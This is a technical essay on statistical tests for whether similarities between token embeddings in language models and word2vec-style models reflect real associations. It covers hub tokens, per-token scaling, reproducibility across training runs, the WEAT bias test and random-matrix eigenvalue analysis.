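Suppose token i has the centred vector rᵢ, and C is the covariance matrix of the dictionary. Under the Gaussian null, the inner products of rᵢ with the other tokens have variance rᵢᵀCrᵢ, which depends on the direction of rᵢ. In the example where one direction accounts for 5% of the variance, a token of length 1 along that direction has inner products with a standard deviation of 0.22. For a token of the same length at right angles to it, the standard deviation is 0.015. An inner product of 0.1 is unremarkable for the first token because it is less than half a standard deviation from the mean, but for the second it is 6.6 standard deviations from the mean.

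Real tokens also differ in how crowded their surroundings are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jia and colleagues found that half of all tokens have no neighbour with a cosine above 0.32, while one in ten has a neighbour above 0.54 and one in a hundred above 0.68. Lowering a cutoff below 0.32 to include the half without such a neighbour would also add large numbers of pairs in the crowded regions.

Another difficulty is hubs, which Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) define in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* as items that appear among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They looked for hubs in five open models, making two kinds of comparison with the same output vectors.

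One test compared the token vectors with each model's internal states for 50,000 short passages, as the model does when it chooses its next token. The hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. The more frequent a token was in the text, the more often it appeared among the top ten predictions, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 in every model. These hubs are useful predictions. When Pythia's top prediction for a mixed collection of texts was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens.

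In the other comparison, they matched the output vectors with one another, as a researcher looking for related tokens would. This time, most of the leading hubs were junk, such as padding tokens, long runs of spaces and fragments of computer code. How often a hub appeared was largely unrelated to its frequency in text.

| Model (output vectors, from Nielsen and colleagues) | Hubs by cosine | Most neighbour lists containing one hub | Hubs by straight-line distance | Most neighbour lists containing one hub |
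|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 | 219 | 7,010 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 | 182 | 16,758 |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 | 121 | 49,567 |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 | 92 | 15,492 |
| Llama-3-8B | 157 | 9,633 | 154 | 75,630 |

By straight-line distance, one Llama 3 token is among the ten nearest neighbours of more than half the vocabulary. Short vectors can produce this effect. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, but a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to both is only about 1.005 from each, so it is closer to each than they are to each other. Quemy found clusters of short rows in the input matrices of most models examined.

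Cosines remove the effect of vector length, and the largest counts in the table fall sharply, but many hubs remain. In Llama 3, 157 tokens (0.12% of the vocabulary) occupy about 23% of all nearest-neighbour places.

Hubs can form without a linguistic cause. *GICDM* (2026) generated 20,000 points from a standard normal distribution and found that they formed more pronounced hubs as the number of dimensions grew. If a token is a little closer than the others to the centre of the data, it will be a little closer to almost everything. A token's nearest neighbour may therefore be a poor guide to what the token is related to, even when the cosine between them easily passes the test.

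### Scoring each token against its own background

One remedy is to measure each inner product on the scale of the token it belongs to. Efron's *Simultaneous inference* (2008) suggests subtracting the local median and dividing by the local spread when groups of cases have different backgrounds. For token embeddings, this gives

zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where xᵢⱼ is the cosine of tokens i and j, mᵢ is the median of token i's cosines with the whole vocabulary, and sᵢ is half the distance between their 16th and 84th percentiles. For a normal curve, sᵢ equals the standard deviation, but a few very close neighbours hardly affect it.

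A pair's score depends on which token's background is used. Suppose "cup" and a hub have a cosine of 0.12. If the cosines of "cup" have a median of 0.02 and a spread of 0.02, the pair scores 5 against that background. If the hub's cosines have a median of 0.08 and a spread of 0.04, the pair scores 1 against the hub's background. Keeping the lower score rejects the pair, which is the safer choice because almost any token would look close to this hub.

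Local scaling uses the nearest neighbours instead of the whole distribution. It replaces the distance d between x and y with

1 − e^(−d²/(σₓσ_y)),

where σₓ is the distance from x to its m-th nearest neighbour, for some chosen m. For vectors of length 1, d² equals 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine. Take two pairs, each with a cosine of 0.4. If the tenth neighbour of both tokens has a cosine of 0.1, the scaled distance is 0.49. If it has a cosine of 0.45, the scaled distance is 0.66, so the same cosine counts for less in the more crowded region.

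The evidence that such methods help is mixed and comes from other kinds of embedding. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that methods that rescale neighbourhoods do better than centring when matching items of different kinds, such as pictures and captions. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tested local scaling on embeddings of newsgroup posts and dropped it because it reduced errors in fewer cases than other methods. The *scikit-hubness* (2019) package can measure hubs as well as reduce them, so a researcher can check whether hubs are a problem in a dictionary before changing it.

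Local scaling can also hide real associations. The name of a month has 11 close neighbours, the names of the other months. With m set to 10, its distances are scaled by the distance to its tenth neighbour, which may be another month. Scaled distances between months would then look ordinary. Per-token z-scores are less vulnerable because 11 close neighbours barely change a median taken over tens of thousands of tokens.

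Frequency needs a different adjustment because rare tokens tend to resemble one another, so a background that mixes rare and common tokens is too low for pairs of rare ones. Efron argues in *Rejoinder* that cases collected together do not always belong in the same test. A researcher could sort tokens into frequency bands and compare each pair only with other pairs from the same two bands. Tokens could also be grouped by script, but then the test could no longer detect that two tokens share a script.

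### Inspecting the pairs that pass

People are good at finding connections between words, so anyone judging a list of neighbours needs a control. An informal experiment on GPT-2-large took random vectors in the model's 1,280-dimensional embedding space and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine to each. Most lists were a jumble, but in perhaps 20% of them many of the tokens seemed related. One list, for example, included several present-tense verbs in the form used with "he" or "she".

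The 20% is one person's impression. The reader may have imagined some of the connections, while others may be real because a random direction can happen to pass close to a cluster of related tokens. Showing the reader lists of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would measure how often they imagine connections.

In a fair test, a reader judges real neighbour lists shuffled together with both kinds of control, without knowing which is which. Suppose the reader calls 60% of the real lists related, and 20% of the lists made from random tokens. If the reader also imagines a connection in 20% of the real lists that have none, the share of real lists with a genuine connection is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 50%.

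Even a genuine link may have little to do with meaning. In Hu's six models, 26–42% of the links join tokens that differ only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. In each model, at least 99 of the 100 most-linked tokens contain no letters or digits, and most are brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks. To test whether variants of the same string explained the clustering, Hu merged them into one item and did the same to the Gaussian null. The largest group then held 2.9–11.9% of the items in the real models and 22–63% under the null. Duplicate spellings therefore do not fully explain the small clusters, although Hu leaves open what they represent.

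Yao and Xu traced one group of embeddings with high mutual cosines back to the training text. The group contained "/a", "/b", "/c" and similar tokens, which were usually followed by "*" or ")". The token "/e" never occurred in the text and was not in the group. These associations are real products of training, but they reflect the tokens' shared position in formulas or code.

A more specific null model can rule out one such explanation at a time. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compared the similarities between words in different image-reading models. Words of the same length might look alike in images, so it shuffled the word labels only among words of equal length. This shuffle preserves any effect of length, so agreement well above the shuffled values must have another source. For token embeddings, the equivalent is to compare a pair such as "queen" and "prince"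 with pairs that match it in frequency, script, capitalization and leading spaces.

A very small p-value cannot replace such a comparison. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) measured how many of a text's nearest neighbours two models share. If the models chose neighbours at random, the probability of an overlap of at least 40% would be about 10^(−143,449). This rules out random choice, but the probability would be just as small if the models agreed only because both grouped texts by language or length. The paper gives more weight to its finding that layers at similar depths overlap more than layers at different depths.

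## Does the association reappear in another model or matrix?

A pair of tokens can pass every test within one matrix even if its inner product comes from the random numbers used to start training. One way to check is to retrain the model on the same text with different random numbers. Overlap that reflects the text should reappear in the same pairs, while overlap left over from the starting vectors should appear in different ones.

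A simple model shows what such a comparison measures. Let the cosine of tokens i and j in run a be

xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ = sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾,

where s is the same in every run and e is noise that varies independently between runs. If the noise has the same variance in two runs, the correlation between their cosines over all pairs is

Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)),

which is the reproducible share of the variance. Small cosines dominate this figure because they are so numerous. A low correlation is therefore compatible with near-perfect agreement about the few large values.

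### Comparing separately trained matrices

Each run orients its vectors arbitrarily, so a token's vector in one run is little help in predicting its vector in another. Cosines are still directly comparable across runs, because rotation doesn't change them.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two separately trained versions of OLMo-1B, one that uses a single matrix for input and output (tied) and one that uses separate matrices. The average cosine between a token's vector in the tied matrix and its vector in the untied version's output matrix was 0.014. It was 0.669 after the best-fitting rotation of the whole matrix.

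Fitting a rotation creates some agreement by itself, though. Another comparison in the same paper used 36,938 tokens in 2,560 dimensions. At that size, two sets of random vectors would reach an average cosine of about 0.22 after fitting, according to a calculation from random-matrix theory. Comparing inner products avoids this problem because it requires no fitting.

Inner products between trained vectors can retain some of the overlap between their starting vectors. In the OLMo version with separate matrices, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps the average cosine between a vector and its starting value was 0.87 in the input matrix and 0.56 in the output matrix. Suppose each vector is c times its starting vector plus a change unrelated to any starting vector. An inner product then keeps c² of the initial overlap, which is 76% for the input matrix and 31% for the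 output matrix if c is the average cosine. At the end of training in Pythia-1B, the cosines were 0.32 and 0.21, so by the same calculation only about 10% and 4% would remain. These are averages, and rare tokens probably keep more of their starting input vectors because those vectors receive few updates.

### Repeated runs of word2vec

Researchers first studied this kind of variation in simpler models. The best known, word2vec (2013), gives each word a vector and trains it to predict nearby words. In *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding*, Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury (2016) trained word2vec on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of about 580,000 terms. At each of 100, 200, 300 and 400 dimensions, they trained five models that differed only in their random starting point.

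To see where the models disagreed, they took 100 varied terms, grouped the pairs by their cosine in one model, and averaged the absolute change in cosine between that model and a second one for each group. The average change shrank as the cosine rose. It was also smaller in models with more dimensions, although 300 and 400 dimensions gave similar results.

Part of the extra stability at high cosines comes from geometry and would appear even if the vectors of related words were no more stable than those of other words. If one vector shifts slightly in a random direction, its cosine z with another vector changes by an amount proportional to √(1 − z²), so the same shift moves a cosine of 0.8 only 60% as far as a cosine of zero.

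Rekabsaz and colleagues then looked for a cutoff between related and unrelated terms. They treated the five cosines of each pair as samples from a normal distribution, which gave the probability that the pair's cosine would exceed a given level. Adding these probabilities over the vocabulary gave a term's expected number of neighbours above that level. They set the cutoff where a typical term has 1.6 expected neighbours, because that is the average number of single-word synonyms in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. The cutoffs were 0.818, 0.756, 0.708 and 0.675, from the lowest dimension to the highest.

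The cutoffs depend mostly on the synonym count. Aiming for five neighbours per term would give lower cutoffs from the same models. WordNet's average number of synonyms also fits few individual words, since the standard deviation is 3.1, and the pairs that pass the cutoff are often not synonyms. In 300 dimensions, "book" passed with "publish", "foreword" and "essay", and "Einstein" passed with "relativity".

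The cutoffs also don't mark the highest cosine expected by chance. Among 580,000 random vectors, a term's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 0.25 in 400. This chance level halves from 100 to 400 dimensions, while the cutoff falls by only 17%.

The cutoffs worked well in search when Rekabsaz and colleagues used them to add related terms to queries in four document collections. Average precision improved significantly over plain search in 11 of 16 combinations of collection and dimension, and no cutoff performed significantly worse than the best one found by trial. Adding a fixed number of nearest neighbours helped slightly with one or two neighbours, but adding more quickly did harm. The cutoffs added nothing to nearly half of the query terms, so the results support a method that allows a word to have no closely related terms. The cutoff values do not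 transfer to language models. A cutoff of 0.675 would reject nearly everything in Qwen3-8B, where Jia and colleagues found an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.23.

*Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020), a master's thesis on how much word vectors vary between runs, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 128 runs each of word2vec, GloVe and fastText in each of seven languages. GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, and fastText builds word vectors from fragments of words. For "cat" and "dog" in English word2vec, the first three runs gave cosines of 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782, and the last gave 0.6837. In tests on 10,000 random word pairs, each pair's cosines across runs were mostly consistent with a normal distribution, as Rekabsaz and colleagues had assumed, though word2vec in Hindi and Finnish departed from it.

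The four printed values for "cat" and "dog" have a standard deviation of about 0.003, while Rettenmeier's overall measure implies about 0.022 for a typical English pair. The higher cosine of "cat" and "dog" would reduce that only to 0.016 by geometry alone. This pair therefore seems steadier than most, though it is only one example.

A small change in cosine can move a word many places in a list of nearest neighbours. Eight of the ten words closest to "momentum" in one run were also among the ten closest in another, but "spin" dropped from 12th place to 29th when its cosine fell only from 0.569 to 0.546, because many other words had cosines in that range.

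### Changing the text as well

Training repeatedly on the same text reproduces any chance patterns in that text. To separate variation due to training from variation due to the text, Rettenmeier trained models on the same documents in a fixed order, in shuffled order, and after resampling, which draws documents at random so that some appear several times and others not at all. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a pair's cosines in two runs on Polish Wikipedia, calculated from the thesis's measure.

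| Method | Fixed order | Shuffled | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

If the randomness of training and the choice of documents are independent sources of variation, the squares of their effects add up. Training randomness then accounts for 28% of the squared difference between resampled word2vec models, 14% for GloVe and 64% for fastText, and the choice of documents accounts for the rest. A researcher who changed only the random seed would miss most of the uncertainty in word2vec and GloVe.

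This matters most for rare words. They varied about as much as common words between runs on shuffled text, but resampling added more variation for rare words in word2vec and GloVe, which learn each word separately. A rare pair can therefore look reproducible because every run learns from the same few sentences.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) presents GloVe-V, a method for estimating some of this uncertainty from a single GloVe model. GloVe learns two vectors for each word, w for when it is the central word and v for when it is context. It fits them so that, apart from two constants, the inner product wᵢ · vⱼ approximates the logarithm of Xᵢⱼ, the weighted count of word j near word i. GloVe-V works in three steps.

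1. Hold all the context vectors and constants at their trained values. Finding wᵢ then becomes a weighted linear regression, with the logarithms of the counts as data and the coordinates of wᵢ as coefficients.
2. Estimate the error variance σᵢ² from how badly the fitted vector reproduces the counts. The covariance matrix of wᵢ is σᵢ² (Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹, where f gives less weight to rare co-occurrences. Fewer observations generally produce a larger variance.
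3. Carry this variance through to the cosine, using its rate of change with respect to each coordinate.

Vallebueno and colleagues ranked health-care occupations by their cosine with "doctor" in a collection of 20th-century American English. They could not reliably order the top three, or those ranked fourth to tenth. For example, the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10. Both words' cosines with "doctor" may still be far above the background, but that is a separate comparison.

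GloVe-V's standard errors depended more on word frequency than did those from resampling documents, and either method can give the larger error. If many documents use a rare word in the same way, its embedding may vary little under resampling, even though its counts are sparse. The embedding of a word concentrated in a few documents varies a lot, because some samples leave those documents out.

The method covers only words with more distinct context words than the vectors have dimensions. In a smaller newspaper collection, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional ones. The method also treats the context vectors as exact and applies only to GloVe. The formula has no direct counterpart for a language model's token embeddings, because they are not solutions of a separate regression for each token.

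### Token embeddings across language models

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Models in a family share a vocabulary, so their tokens match up. Lee and colleagues took the same 20,000 tokens from each model, calculated the cosine between every pair of their embeddings, and correlated these values between models.

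Most models in the same family had highly correlated cosines despite having different numbers of dimensions, but the correlation was low for Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, only the output cosines correlated strongly with those of other models.

Tokens' neighbourhoods were mostly similar between models even where the correlation over all pairs was low. Lee and colleagues also approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Most tokens had very similar weights, and the same trend held for Llama 3's input matrices. This is the pattern to expect if the close neighbours come from the text and much of the variation among small input cosines comes from something else.

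Some tokens had no similarity between models. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tokens were in the vocabulary but absent from the training text, so their vectors stayed close to their random starting values. If so, they can serve as a control group, because their overlaps should not recur in another model.

This evidence is weaker than a comparison of models trained with different random seeds would be, because Lee and colleagues had no information about the training data and assumed that models in a family shared much of it. The near-perfect agreement between base models and their instruction-tuned versions is not a replication either, since tuning starts from the base model's weights.

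Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours. Each row of the table compares a tied model with one with separate matrices.

| Models, from Lopardo and colleagues (tied; separate) | Tied matrix and separate output matrix | Tied matrix and separate input matrix | Input and output matrix of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B; OLMo-1B-0724 | 73% | 50% | 46% |
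| Qwen3-4B; Qwen3-8B | 71% | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B; Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 37% | 61% |

Random neighbours would overlap by about 0.03% for the 36,938 tokens in the last row, so every value is far above chance. In the first two rows, output-like matrices from different models agree better than the two matrices of one model do. A tied matrix counts as output-like because it learns mostly from prediction errors. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient size over the first 1,000 steps.

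A pair that stands out in only one of a model's two matrices may therefore reflect that matrix's function rather than noise. But the third row shows the opposite order, and each comparison uses only one training run per model. The OLMo versions were also trained on different editions of the same text collection, so they differed in data as well as in random starting values.

### The two matrices of Llama 2

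In *Statistical relationship between input and output token&lt;--&gt;vector dictionaries*, Wray compared each token pair's inner product in a single model's input matrix with its inner product in the same model's output matrix. The correlation was 0.29 over 51 million sampled values. This is slightly too high because Wray's code includes each token's inner product with itself, which is large in both matrices. Based on the reported averages, leaving those out would lower the correlation to about 0.27.

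Even a correlation of 0.27 need not reflect any link between particular tokens. Suppose each inner product is aᵢ + aⱼ + rᵢⱼ, where aᵢ depends only on token i and rᵢⱼ depends on the pair. If the a values are identical in both matrices and the r values are unrelated, the correlation is 2Var(a) / (2Var(a) + Var(r)). With standard deviations of 0.01 for a and 0.02 for r, it is 0.33. Token frequency could produce this pattern if it affected both matrices in similar ways. Centring both matrices first would remove the a terms from the inner products, but Wray did not do this.

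Large inner products agree much more closely between the two matrices. Of the roughly 470,000 pairs above 0.1 in the input matrix, 99.3% had a positive inner product in the output matrix, compared with 82% of all pairs. Of the 15,540 pairs above 0.2 in the input matrix, only 21 were negative in the output matrix, and 55% were above 0.2 there too.

Wray compares the 55% with 0.03%, the share of pairs that reach 0.2 in the input matrix. The right baseline is the share in the output matrix, which is probably higher because output values spread more widely. Even if it were ten times higher, 55% would still be more than 180 times the baseline.

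The signs also give a rough estimate of the share of pairs above 0.1 that are background. Suppose related pairs are always positive in the output matrix and background pairs are negative 18% of the time, like pairs in general. If b is the background share, then 0.18b = 0.007, so b is about 4%. For pairs above 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.8%.

It is doubtful that an unrelated pair with a high input value has no more than the usual chance of a positive output value, as the second assumption requires. If the correlation of 0.27 applied equally to background pairs, and their values followed normal curves, only about 3% of those above 0.1 in the input matrix would be negative in the output matrix. The same 0.7% of negatives would then imply that about a quarter of the pairs are background. Relaxing the first assumption would lower the estimate, because some of the negatives could then be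 related pairs. The earlier histogram test gave a background share of 9% with a normal background and about half with heavier tails, so the sign test does not settle how many pairs just above 0.1 are background. It does add to the evidence that pairs above 0.2 are related.

If the two matrices started from independent random numbers, their agreement makes the random start an unlikely cause of most large values. But the matrices don't provide independent evidence about the language, because they were trained together on the same text as parts of one network.

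### What else can recur

Associations between tokens with similar spellings reappear reliably across models. *Kronecker Embeddings* examined six trained language models and found that typographic variants cluster in both the tied and untied ones. Much of the agreement between neighbour lists could therefore come from pairs such as "cat" and "Cat". Removing these variants before calculating the overlap would show how much agreement remains.

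An association that arises from an accident of the training text recurs in other models trained on that text. A second model trained on Yao and Xu's collection would probably learn the same tight group of "/a", "/b" and similar tokens. Comparing models from different developers does not fully rule out such accidents if both models learned from the same popular web pages.

Some effects of geometry can also reappear. A token whose vector is unusually short because the token is rare may be short in every run, and so become a hub by straight-line distance each time. If a network has to overlap some unrelated items, the training data may determine which overlaps do the least harm. The same unrelated pair could then share a direction across runs, and reproducibility alone would not distinguish it from a real association.

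In a stricter test, a researcher would train two models from different random starts, on halves of a text collection that share no documents. They would then centre both matrices, select pairs in the first, and test only those pairs in the second. Testing fewer pairs also makes the correction for multiple comparisons less strict. Scaling up Wray's sample gives about 155,000 pairs above 0.2 in Llama 2's whole input dictionary. A Bonferroni correction for that many pairs sets the threshold at about 5.0 standard deviations on a normal curve, compared with 6.4 for all 512 million pairs.

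## Do the small values carry information when taken together?

The tests described so far apply to one pair at a time. A typical pair in Llama 2 has an inner product within about one standard deviation of the background mean, so these tests can't show whether its value is noise or part of a weak pattern across many pairs.

Suppose the inner products between two related groups of tokens average 0.005 above the background. The normal curve fitted earlier to Llama 2's input dictionary has a standard deviation of 0.025, so this shift moves each pair by only a fifth of a standard deviation. No test of a single pair could detect it. But the average of n independent pairs has a standard error of 0.025/√n. With 225 pairs, the standard error is 0.00167, so a shift of 0.005 equals three standard errors. Chance also affects the measured average, so a study of this size would reach three standard errors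 only half the time. With 400 pairs, it would do so 84% of the time.

Pairs that share tokens provide less evidence. Two groups of 15 tokens form 225 pairs, but each token appears in 15 of them. Suppose each token shifts all of its own inner products by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the total spread stays at 0.025. The standard error of the average then rises to about 0.0039, and a shift of 0.005 is only 1.3 standard errors. Reaching three standard errors would take about 75 tokens in each group, or some 5,600 pairs.

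### The Word Embedding Association Test

A group test can cancel these token-wide shifts by comparing several averages. The best-known example is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016) to look for associations that psychologists had already measured in people, such as the tendency to associate flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The test uses two sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant).

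1. For each target word w, average its cosines with the words in A, then subtract the average of its cosines with the words in B. Call the result s(w).
2. Add up s(w) over the words in X and subtract the sum over the words in Y. This gives the test statistic S.
3. Pool the words of X and Y, divide the pool into two sets of the original size in every possible way, and recalculate S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the original one.

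If a target word is slightly close to everything, the first subtraction cancels that effect. The second does the same for the attribute words. The result depends on the particular combination of target and attribute words.

The flower test has 25 words in each set, so it combines 2,500 cosines. If these were independent with a standard deviation of 0.025, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 2 × 0.025/25, or 0.002. A shift of 0.005 in both the flower–pleasant and insect–unpleasant pairs adds up to 0.01, which is five standard errors. Another standard test compares men's and women's names with words for career and family, using eight words per set. Its standard error would be 0.00625, so the same shift would probably go undetected.

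With eight words in each target set, there are 12,870 ways to split the combined words into two equal sets, few enough to check them all. With 25 words in each, there are about 126 trillion, so researchers sample them. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) sampled 100,000 splits for each test.

The p-value doesn't depend on a normal distribution, because every division of the target words uses the real vectors. But the attribute words stay fixed, so the p-value doesn't reflect the uncertainty from choosing those particular words.

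### How the test can mislead

Studies usually report an effect size along with the p-value. The effect size is the average s(w) in X minus the average in Y, divided by the standard deviation of s(w) over all the target words. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

The effect size does not depend on the overall scale of the cosines. Suppose the two words in X score 0.003 and 0.002, and the two in Y score 0 and −0.001. The averages differ by 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.0016, so the effect size is 1.9. Multiplying all four scores by a hundred would give the same result. But there are only six ways to assign two of the four words to X and two to Y, so chance would produce this division one time in six.

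In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the largest values possible. They used this to deliberately produce contradictory results. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Ethayarajh and colleagues call both results highly significant, with a p-value of 0. But with one word per target set, the two target words can be divided between the sets in only two ways, so the formula can give only 0 or 0.5. Permutation tests normally count the original division, which would raise the 0 to 0.5.

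Averaging inflates the effect size in larger tests too. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that the test averages each word's cosines, then divides by the spread of those averages. With 25 attribute words in a set, averaging shrinks random variation by a factor of five, so the same difference looks five times as large. In the paper's simulations of unrelated words, about 38% of the samples scored at least as high as a real result that had seemed large.

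Word frequency can also produce a difference. In word2vec, common words have longer vectors. If a target word has the same inner product with two attribute words, its cosine is smaller with the one whose vector is longer. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the test implicitly requires both sets of attribute words to be equally common. The double subtraction corrects neither this problem nor the tendency of rare tokens to resemble one another. If the words in X and A are rare and those in Y and B are common, S can be positive without any link in meaning.

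The result also depends on how the researcher prepares the vectors. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and ten gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests that compared European-American and African-American names. For GPT-2, weapons were closer than musical instruments to pleasant words in the raw vectors, with an effect size of −0.87. Whitening changed it to 1.05. People reliably associate instruments, more than weapons, with pleasant words, so the whitened result is more plausible there. The tests on names have no comparable check to show which version to trust. These GPT-2 vectors come from the model's final layer and have an average cosine of 0.997, so whitening might have less effect on a token matrix.

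A significant result with word sets chosen in advance is still good evidence that small cosines contain a pattern. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm an association but can't prove that none exists. The words might also form a pattern that the researcher did not think to test.

### What an inner product of zero means in word2vec

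In word2vec, two words can have an inner product of zero because they are strongly associated. This follows from a result about pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often chance would bring them together:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of x and y. PMI is zero if the pair occurs as often as expected by chance, 0.69 if it occurs twice as often, and −0.69 if half as often.

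The usual version of word2vec learns two vectors for each word, a word vector w and a context vector c. It learns to tell real pairs from the text apart from false ones, which it makes by drawing context words at random. For every real pair it draws k false ones. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and chance predicts m. The false pairs will then include it about km times. If the inner product w · c is x, training tries to maximize

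n log σ(x) + km log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The maximum is where n(1 − σ(x)) = kmσ(x), so e^x = n/(km). Since log(n/m) is the PMI,

w · c = PMI − log k.

Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014, and *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) describes its influence on later work. With k = 5, the target is −1.61 for two unrelated words and zero for a pair that occurs five times as often as chance predicts. Every inner product has such a target, so a small value can be as informative as a large one.

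Real models only approximate these targets. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the original proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words. With fewer dimensions, the vectors can't match every target at once. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) expresses the approximation as a weighted least-squares problem, in which pairs with little weight can have large errors.

Some evidence also suggests that the negative targets matter less. Many methods set every negative PMI to zero before computing word vectors. According to *Why So Down?* (2019), this works well in practice, although it is unclear what information is lost. Negative values are often poorly measured. For example, a pair expected to occur 0.1 times by chance will probably not appear in the text at all, and its PMI is then minus infinity.

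### Why the result does not carry over to two token embeddings

Levy and Goldberg's formula describes the product of a word vector and a context vector, which come from different matrices. To apply it to two word vectors, Ethayarajh and colleagues must also assume that the context matrix is a constant multiple of the word matrix. Training doesn't guarantee this because, as in the matrix-factorization models discussed earlier, a stretch in one of word2vec's matrices can be offset in the other.

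A different assumption gives a more intuitive result. Let M be the table of all the products w · c, with one row per word and one column per context. If the context vectors are spread equally in all directions, the inner product of word vectors i and j is proportional to

Σ_c M_ic M_jc,

a sum over all contexts c. It therefore compares the two words' entire patterns of association. "Cup" and "mug" could have a large inner product even if they seldom occur together, because they occur near the same words. A small value could come from two words with nothing in common or from many large terms that cancel.

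In a language model, the closest counterpart to w · c is a token's output score, h · u. This score equals the logarithm of the token's predicted probability plus an amount shared by all tokens, so training gives it a target whether it is large or small. Training sets no such target for the inner product of two input embeddings. Small values there may still reflect the text, but the word2vec result doesn't prove that they do.

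### How strong must a pattern be to stand out from noise?

A researcher can also look for weak patterns without choosing groups. Let E be a centred embedding matrix with V rows, one for each token, and d columns. The matrix EEᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of tokens. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of EᵀE, so the d eigenvalues of EᵀE/V summarize all the pairs. These eigenvalues are also the variances along the principal directions, and they determine the effective dimension.

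If every entry of E were independent noise with variance σ², all directions would have the same true variance. The measured variances would still differ a little because the number of tokens is finite. For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how they are distributed. They fill a range, called the bulk, between

σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², where c = d/V.

For the smallest GPT-2, c is 0.0153 and the bulk extends from 0.77 to 1.26 times the average eigenvalue. For a matrix with the shape of Llama 2's dictionaries, the bulk extends from 0.41 to 1.84 times the average.

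*How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) models a weak pattern added to the noise. The tokens are split into two equal groups. Every vector in one group contains an extra vector g, and every vector in the other contains −g. The inner product of two tokens in the same group rises by g · g on average, and that of a mixed pair falls by the same amount. The true variance along g becomes σ² + g · g. An eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if this variance exceeds σ²(1 + √c), a threshold known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

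If the noise vectors have length 1, then σ² = 1/d, and the smallest shift that produces a separate eigenvalue is

g · g = 1/√(dV).

That is the standard deviation of a single random inner product, 1/√d, divided by √V. For GPT-2, √V is about 224, which gives 0.00016. The eigenvalues can therefore reveal a pattern far too weak for any test of single pairs to detect, even if we don't know in advance which tokens belong to which group.

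This sensitivity depends on the pattern covering the whole vocabulary. If only 100 of GPT-2's tokens contain the extra vector, they add far less to the variance along g, and the shift has to reach about 0.08 to be detectable. Small groups such as the months of the year are easier to find by testing pairs or groups directly.

A direction can also contain a signal while its eigenvalue stays inside the bulk. In the GPT-2 example, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk only when the true variance along its direction is more than 12% above the noise. Below that threshold, the eigenvalues look the same as those of pure noise. The squared cosine between the measured and true directions is only 0.29 when the variance is 15% above the noise, and 0.97 when it is 100% above.

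### Is the bulk of GPT-2's matrix noise?

In an appendix published in May 2026, Seddik applied this kind of analysis to GPT-2's token embeddings. After centring the matrix, Seddik found about 10 to 30 eigenvalues clearly above the rest. The others closely followed a theoretical curve. Seddik concludes that a few signal directions plus isotropic noise describe the matrix well.

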